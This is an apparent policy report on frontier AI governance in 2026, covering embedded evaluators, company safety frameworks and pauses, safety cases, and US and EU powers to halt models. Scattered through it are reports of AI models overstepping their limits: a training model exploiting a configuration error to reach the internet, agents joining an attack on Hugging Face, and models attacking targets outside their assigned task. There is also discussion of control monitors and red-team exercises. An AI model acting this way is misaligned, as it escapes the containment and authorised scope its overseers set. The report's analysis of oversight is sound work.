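| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, training by trial and reward | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
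| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs | "Deep access" to models and systems | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Outside testers are getting far more access than they had in 2024. METR will study a training run, Goodfire will look inside the models, and Transluce can read raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

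Evaluators face tighter limits on talking to OpenAI's staff than on seeing its data. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. She argued that interviews matter because employees show outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

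The AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. But he found that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. He quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired and who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. They see the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he watched outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

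OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Outsiders can't judge whether the firings were justified, but employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, even one the company has approved.

### Who pays, who chooses and who can end the access

Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and office space. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. He also compares Goodfire's project to contract work.

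OpenAI chose all four evaluators. It also approves each Transluce staff member who will work on site, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, since a stolen frontier model could do great harm. A listed company also chooses and pays its financial auditors, but the law sets their standards and a regulator can punish them. OpenAI's evaluators have no regulator to support them if the company refuses a request, and nobody would punish them for a lenient report.

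OpenAI decides whether to give Transluce more access, and Transluce's published terms don't explain what happens if OpenAI ends the pilot early. Transluce can take disagreements to executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. OpenAI can request redactions before publication, but Transluce may disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain its limits publicly as essential. This right is the evaluators' best protection, because a company that refuses access too often can expect its refusals to be made public.

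Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer described a problem that left no trace in the records, OpenAI could keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it, and Apollo could disclose only that OpenAI had declined.

The earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack suffered from a lack of time. The researchers got two days on site at first and six in total, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Apollo should be able to do better with four months.

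ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI has also linked the embedded assessments to the White House Accord, saying that they "support our commitments" to independent assessment. If the government accepts that claim, OpenAI may already have its external auditor, on weaker terms than Altman promised in September.

### Grades

| | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Voluntary; Biden's reporting duty is graded binding but narrower, withdrawn | The June 2026 order and the White House Accord |
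| US states | Binding but narrower | Illinois's yearly audits from 2028 |
| European Union | Binding but narrower | Mandatory evaluations, which developers may run themselves; the AI Office's power to test |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary | The institute's tests, by agreement with developers |
| Developers | Voluntary | External testing and the embedded evaluators |

The states' grade depends entirely on Illinois, whose audits haven't begun. The EU's grade would be "voluntary" if it were based on the Code alone, since only signatories promise to use external evaluators. OpenAI's evaluators will see more of a model's development than any law requires, but the developers' grade is still "voluntary" because OpenAI set the limits on their access and can change them.

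## Companies' if-then commitments

An outside tester can tell a developer that its model has become dangerous, but the developer decides how to respond. Bengio and colleagues wanted companies to commit publicly, in advance, to what they would do in that case. They also wanted regulators to draw on the best of these if-then commitments when writing rules for all companies.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published if-then commitments, and California had passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish them. In 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to stop. OpenAI had promised to halt development at a certain threshold until it had specified stronger safeguards, and in 2026 it built a model that crossed that threshold.

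### How one commitment works

Companies usually put their if-then commitments in a single public document, a frontier safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical.

A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a "novice", someone with basic technical training, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help has to go beyond what the novice could have got from tools available in 2021. If a model crosses this threshold, OpenAI has to protect it against theft to a set standard, and must have strong safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it. In practice the process has four steps:

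1. Staff test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. The tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release of the agent, and OpenAI decides beforehand which scores would suggest that the model has crossed the threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies by outsiders.
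3. If the model has crossed it, staff report on the planned safeguards and on how well they work. These might include training the model to refuse, monitoring users, or restricting access to trusted customers.
4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

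If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the commitment also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A model reaches this threshold if it could help an expert create a new threat as dangerous as the worst known pathogens.

The weak point is the word "meaningful", because the scores only inform a judgement that the company makes about its own product. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found this version clearer than OpenAI's first but not "much of a commitment", because it sets no standard for how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

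### From one company to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, a month before the scientists' preprint. METR had introduced the idea earlier that year, so the scientists endorsed a practice that had already begun. OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, three days before the *Science* paper.

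The day after the paper came out, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain how they would stay below them, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't. They also promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

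| | Signed | Had published a framework by December 2025 | Had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original signatories | 16 | 10: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | 6: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Later signatories | 4 | 2: Magic, NVIDIA | 2 |

Based on the count of published frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), at least six of the original sixteen companies missed the Paris deadline, or seven if xAI's draft, which it didn't finish until August 2025, doesn't count. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026. Companies that broke the promise faced little beyond some bad publicity, since the Seoul commitments contain no penalty.

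### What the frameworks contain

METR recorded which of nine common elements each of the twelve frameworks contains. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, and eleven describe how the company will protect model weights. Only nine set capability thresholds. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA commit to safeguards without setting thresholds, so nobody can tell when they would have to apply stronger ones. Nine companies state conditions for stopping a release, and eight for stopping development. Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all nine elements.

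METR's test was generous because it recorded only whether an element was present. For example, METR credits xAI with thresholds, although xAI's framework describes measures the company "may utilize". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied a harder test in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scoring the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the third version of their study, scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

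No company scored 25% or more on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" without defining them, and kept the right to decide later whether to pause. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies, and used a benchmark that SaferAI staff helped design. They concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

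But inexperience doesn't fully explain the low scores. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median company scores 20%, even though steps like appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor don't require any new science.

Neither study shows whether companies keep their promises. The best evidence on that comes from the promises companies made to the Biden White House from July 2023, which were older and vaguer than the Seoul commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided those promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked sixteen companies against them, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83%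 and Apple at 13%.

The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of such protection, and companies have good reasons to keep some of their security secret. Three of the eleven (Cohere, Meta and NVIDIA) now describe weight security in their frameworks, but readers can't verify those descriptions.

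The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent assessment. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. On safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four had no framework, and none scored above a D-.

Three of the reviewers (Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj) co-wrote the 2024 paper, and the institute campaigns against superintelligence, so a strict verdict was likely. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind also rank below Anthropic in the much drier study by Stelling and colleagues. The scientists got the independent scrutiny they asked for, but it was mostly scrutiny of documents.

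### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Under version 3.0, which took effect that day, Anthropic would only consider pausing, depending partly on how far ahead of its competitors it was. METR's count of eight companies with conditions for stopping development is based partly on the earlier version.

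Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It also said that a company can't achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as security against state-backed hackers. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic also added a roadmap of dated goals. On 19 February, for example, it gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that does at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October. Dated goals are easier to check than a promise to pause in some future emergency, although Anthropic judged the result itself. They don't specify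 when the company would pause.

One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause commitments too, and that some companies now make their promises depend on what rivals do.

Anthropic's worry about competitors is reasonable. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2024 that, without research breakthroughs, developers would have to either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind rivals who take more risks, which was one of their reasons for wanting binding rules. But the critics are right that the revision weakened the commitment. If a pause depends on having a lead, it is least likely when rivals are close, which is when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

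### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. As in biology, OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified the safeguards.

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place.

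OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had also isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches.

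OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it classed Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It began releasing the model on 3 September.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads "halt" and "specified". OpenAI can argue that it specified new controls in August and stopped whatever fell short of them. But it never published a Critical standard, so outsiders can't tell whether the controls met one. OpenAI also said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August it was still planning that update. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that most of the framework dated from 2023. OpenAI made a real sacrifice by slowing down, but on a strict reading it did less than it had promised.

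The evidence for releasing Astra also looks weaker in hindsight. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test in which a model could attack decoy targets instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But in the British institute's test, published four weeks later, a pre-release version of Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The tests differ, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but a second evaluator's results would still have been useful before the release.

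It is also unclear who inside OpenAI was checking. The Financial Times reported that in July the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What caused the pauses of 2026

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

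OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites both decisions as examples of the company holding back to meet its safety standards. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. It also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January and set a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei called the delay proactive and not a response to an incident.

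| Pause | What stopped | Reason | Did a published commitment require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks; its largest run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra | In part |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Astra might be Critical | Yes, and the wording went further |
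| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days | A model in training got onto the internet | No |
| OpenAI, since September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model might not stay within its authorised scope | Probably, if it is as capable as Astra |
| Anthropic, since November | General release of new frontier models; training of the next one for six weeks | Amodei's judgement that safety work needed more time | No |

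Companies were therefore willing to pause, sometimes without having promised to. But only one of the five pauses clearly resulted from an if-then commitment. Two were at least partly responses to security failures, which capability thresholds don't cover. In every case, the company itself decided when to resume.

Anthropic's share price rose on the news of its pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This weakens the argument that investors would punish a company for slowing down, though a rise after a six-week delay is weak evidence of how they would react to a year-long pause.

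### Legal duties to publish

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must explain how the company defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the company chooses the thresholds. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every 72 minutes in 2025. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

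The EU's Code of Practice is more specific. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. The Code lets each company set the boundaries between tiers. Signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office but need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to reduce the risk.

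These rules have had some effect on what the commitments cover. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because persuasion didn't meet the company's definition of severe harm. In May 2026 it published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. That framework's risk tiers include harmful manipulation and loss of control, both of which the Code requires signatories to assess. But OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

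A law that enforces a company's own promises gives the company an incentive to promise less, because doing so reduces its legal risk. Anthropic weakened its pledge eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. There is no evidence that the law was the reason, and the competitive argument explains the change well enough. A legal minimum would remove the incentive, since no company could promise less than the law requires.

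### The race to the top

The scientists hoped that companies would compete to make better commitments and that regulators would build on the best. Companies copied one another at first. OpenAI says that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework influenced OpenAI's choice of risks to track. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices.

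thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting tactic but doubts the strategy. Anthropic has to compete at the frontier to influence its rivals, he argues, and this pushes them to go faster as well. If the best safety practices are still inadequate, the bargain is a bad one.

The promises to stop, by contrast, have become weaker. Since April 2025 OpenAI's framework has allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously, announce the change and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must stay more protective than the rival. These are serious conditions, and there is no sign that OpenAI has used the clause. But if every developer adopted it, the others could end up with safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful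 one.

So the race to the top worked for publishing frameworks but not for promises to stop. Publishing a framework requires little sacrifice, while a company that stops training may fall behind its competitors. The leading developers now seem to accept that separate promises aren't enough. In late November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared capability limits that companies could pass only after proving their safeguards were adequate. They complained that OpenAI had paused to its competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

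This would be an if-then commitment for the whole industry. But the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits, and OpenAI's preferred measure, how well a model predicts text, is hard to compare between companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. So far, holding back has mostly been voluntary.

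### Grades

| | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | No action | The promises of 2023 and the accord of 2026 set no capability thresholds |
| US states | Binding but narrower | SB 53: companies must publish and follow a framework but choose their own thresholds |
| European Union | Binding but narrower | The AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk; the Code's risk tiers |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary | The Seoul commitments, which it secured with South Korea |
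| Developers | Voluntary; Anthropic's unconditional pledge to pause is marked withdrawn | Twelve published frameworks |

The European grade is generous because only companies that sign the Code promise to write a framework. The developers' grade covers companies that differ widely, from OpenAI, which has detailed thresholds, to the eight Seoul signatories that METR found had published nothing.

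## Safety cases, licensing and powers to halt a model

In every pause of 2026, the company that stopped also decided when to restart. Two of the scientists' recommendations would have taken part of that decision away from companies. Developers would have had to show in a safety case that a system is safe, and governments would have been ready to license, restrict and halt exceptionally capable systems. Among Western governments, only the European Union had a law by early December 2026 allowing it to take a dangerous frontier model off its market. Between 19 November and 3 December, members of the US Congress published or rewrote three bills that would create a similar power.

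### What a safety case contains

A developer that wants to release a model that is good at biology would start its safety case with a claim, such as "releasing this model will not materially raise the chance that a novice makes a biological weapon". It would then list the hazards that could make the claim false, and give a mitigation and evidence for each.

| Hazard | Mitigation | Evidence | What a reviewer might ask |
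|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks the model for help | The model refuses, and a filter blocks dangerous answers | Outside testers spent 1,000 hours trying to get past the filter | Could someone with more time succeed? |
| A thief steals the weights and trains the refusals away | Few employees can reach the weights | A hired team tried to steal them and failed | Would this stop a government's hackers? |
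| The model is more capable than its test scores suggest | Staff fine-tune a copy to bring out hidden skills | The copy's scores | Does the model behave differently when tested? |

The reviewer's job is to find weak steps in the argument. Suppose a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests and building a weapon takes ten dangerous answers. Multiplying the odds gives one chance in 10^20 of getting all ten, but this assumes that each miss is independent. A jailbreak that works once will probably work again, so a user who gets the first answer may well get the other nine.

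In a safety case, a developer must explain why a model's test scores mean it is safe enough. If the model behaves well in all 500 test runs, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.6% of runs. At a million tasks a day, that could still mean about 6,000 failures a day. If the developer only had to pass the test, it could stop at 500 runs, but for a safety case it must explain why that many failures would be acceptable, or run more tests.

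Testing requirements and safety cases also differ when nobody knows whether a hazard is real. A developer that only has to pass tests can release the model once it passes them, but one that has to make a safety case can't, because it hasn't shown that the hazard is under control.

Safety cases can fail badly when nobody reads them critically. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe. An AI company that has already set a launch date may be tempted to assume the same about its model.

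### Safety cases in practice

Most of the public work on safety cases for AI has come from the British institute and researchers close to it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) sets out the simplest kind, an argument that a model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm through hacking. The developer lists the ways an attacker might use the model, designs tasks that stand in for each, and shows that the model fails them. This kind of argument stops working once models become good at hacking, as they did in 2026.

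*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent working inside an AI company that might try to smuggle out sensitive data, with a red team playing the disloyal agent. The case rests on the claims that the red team got the most out of the model, that the controls work as well in real use as in the exercise, and that the developer was cautious in extrapolating from one to the other. The attack on Hugging Face also began with agents inside an AI company. A safety case for OpenAI's test environment would have had to show that the one internal service that could fetch software from outside was secure, and the agents got out through that service. The flaw was unknown, so the case might still have been wrong, but reviewers would have known to examine the service.

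Some companies have adopted safety cases voluntarily. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework provides for the company to review its own safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of the framework's critical thresholds.

The EU's Code of Practice comes nearest to requiring safety cases, though it doesn't call them that. Signatories send the AI Office a model report that must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. But developers can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to agree, and companies that haven't signed the Code can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways.

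In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before a frontier training run may continue. This goes further than the Code because it could stop an unreleased model. The requirement would also bind OpenAI's rivals, which would address one of the company's objections to pausing alone. It would add little to developers' existing frameworks if they could approve their own safety cases.

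### The European Commission's power over market access

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and if the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. A developer that ignores such an order faces the same fine as for other breaches of the Act.

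No restriction had become public by early December, four months after the power took effect. That isn't surprising, since regulators usually try dialogue first, which may be confidential. Developers may also make concessions to avoid a formal order, so the power could have an effect without the Commission using it.

The scientists wanted governments to be able to halt development, but the Commission can only act on a model's availability in the European market. For example, withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, would have cut off European customers while OpenAI's own agents kept running in its data centres. The EU also doesn't license models, so a developer needs no approval before release.

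### California's second attempt

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers, before training a model, to build in a way to shut it down. The shutdown would have had to cover the training run and every copy the developer controlled, but the bill would not have given any official the means to trigger it. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill would also have prohibited the release or use of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that after the controversy, several states' bills moved away from liability and towards transparency.

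Newsom's report of November 2026, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends more than he vetoed. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main proposals:

- The state sets baseline safety standards for AI companies, which now write their own.
- Independent verifiers test models throughout training, development and deployment.
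- Companies must have a verified plan for shutting a model down, and the state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state can cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human input.

The shutdown order is a last resort that, according to CalMatters, would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The companies involved in the 2026 incidents generally moved to contain their agents once they knew what was happening, so the order might not have been needed. The verifiers would probably matter more from day to day, because they could notice a problem before the company did.

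According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the cap would limit the computing power a company can devote to AI systems doing AI research. If the company in the earlier example has 150,000 chips and the cap is 10%, its agents could use 15,000 for research. Counting chips is easy, but it is harder to decide whether research is the AI's when, for example, an agent designs a hundred experiments a day and the engineer who approves them is technically in charge.

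None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December. Wiblin reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each house. Wiblin thinks a court challenge is a bigger risk to the plan than Congress overriding it.

### The bills in Congress

Two bipartisan bills reached the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have the Commerce Department license independent organisations to assess the largest developers.

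In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Under the bill, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The disaster would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

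Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The argument has some merit, because the government had restricted two of Anthropic's models in June without a new law, and the draft would have barred every agency except Commerce from suspending a model. In the draft's defence, a judge would protect companies from an administration that uses safety as a pretext. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

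By 30 November Amodei was calling for government authority to block models that fail independent tests (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). He also wanted Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to train its successors (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026). Anthropic has set itself a wait of only 14 days, which fits his argument that one company can't slow down much alone.

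Next, Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and then a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared both bills with Trahan's revised version of FRONTIER.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block | What triggers a block | Timing |
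|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | No outside tester | DHS, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | An incident outside structured testing | Rules due 90 days after enactment |
| Anthropic's October draft | Outside evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk above $1 billion or 50 people | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours |
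| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations licensed by Commerce | Commerce | A dangerous model; the July text defines "imminent catastrophic risk" | In the July text, rules within 180 days and developers' main duties after a year |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A new regulator in Commerce | A model without approval can't be released | Approval needed before each release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary | Unacceptable danger; in an emergency, "serious and immediate danger" | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months |

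MONITOR is the only one of the five that would create a licence in the scientists' sense. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, though that approach has so far fallen short of a veto. They consider SAFE the strongest because government staff would test models before a company uses them internally, and because the federal testing centre could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. SAFE would also make developers liable for some of what their models do.

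The July text of the FRONTIER Act has two weaknesses that a revision could easily fix. First, it treats a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. On a simple reading, a model expected to bring $200 billion in benefits would pass even with a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, since the expected loss is only $100 billion. Second, the government could raise the bill's compute threshold but never lower it, although Chan and colleagues expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall each year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does count any loss of control over a model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt, which would close the largest gap in California's law.

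The Kill Switch Act covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that far worse harm was imminent. No shutdown order would have arrived in time, because OpenAI didn't identify its agents as the source until a week after the attack ended. Evaluators already inside the company, as in SAFE, would have had the best chance of raising the alarm.

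But SAFE's evaluators would arrive late. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, most duties would begin 18 months later, on 1 September 2028. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol. Wiblin thinks measures to slow recursive self-improvement must be in place within nine months.

### The case against licensing

Large companies may want licences because small ones can't afford them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many views on AI safety are sincere. But he sees a conflict of interest, because OpenAI and Anthropic are "definitely vulnerable" to cheaper rivals (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Tom's Hardware).

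High thresholds address part of this objection. In the July text of FRONTIER, independent assessments apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a start-up would be exempt for a long time. The evidence of 2026 also suggests a different kind of capture from the one critics usually describe. Anthropic's own draft bill made the government's power to block models harder to use, and didn't ask for a high barrier to entry. It covered only the largest developers, so the burden would have fallen on Anthropic and its main rivals.

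Licensing rules can also target large companies. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get Congress's approval to operate, and every company to renew its charter every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would need federal approval before release. But if Congress votes on individual companies, approval may go to those with the best lobbyists, which would again create a risk of regulatory capture.

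Delay is a more practical worry. If the federal testing centre had to approve every frontier model tomorrow on its $10 million a year, it would either hold them up for months or approve them without proper checks. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that a release gate is only as strong as the staff who run it. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verifiers, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that a market of competing verifiers can keep up better than fixed rules. But developers that can choose their verifier have a reason to choose a lenient one. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testers could be faster and more independent. With so few companies to cover, government testing seems the better option, provided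 Congress pays for it.

The hardest objection to answer concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best are Chinese. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla report from September that put open models just over four months behind the leading closed American models. If Washington refused to license a dangerous American model, an open model might reach the same capability a few months later, and no company could switch it off.

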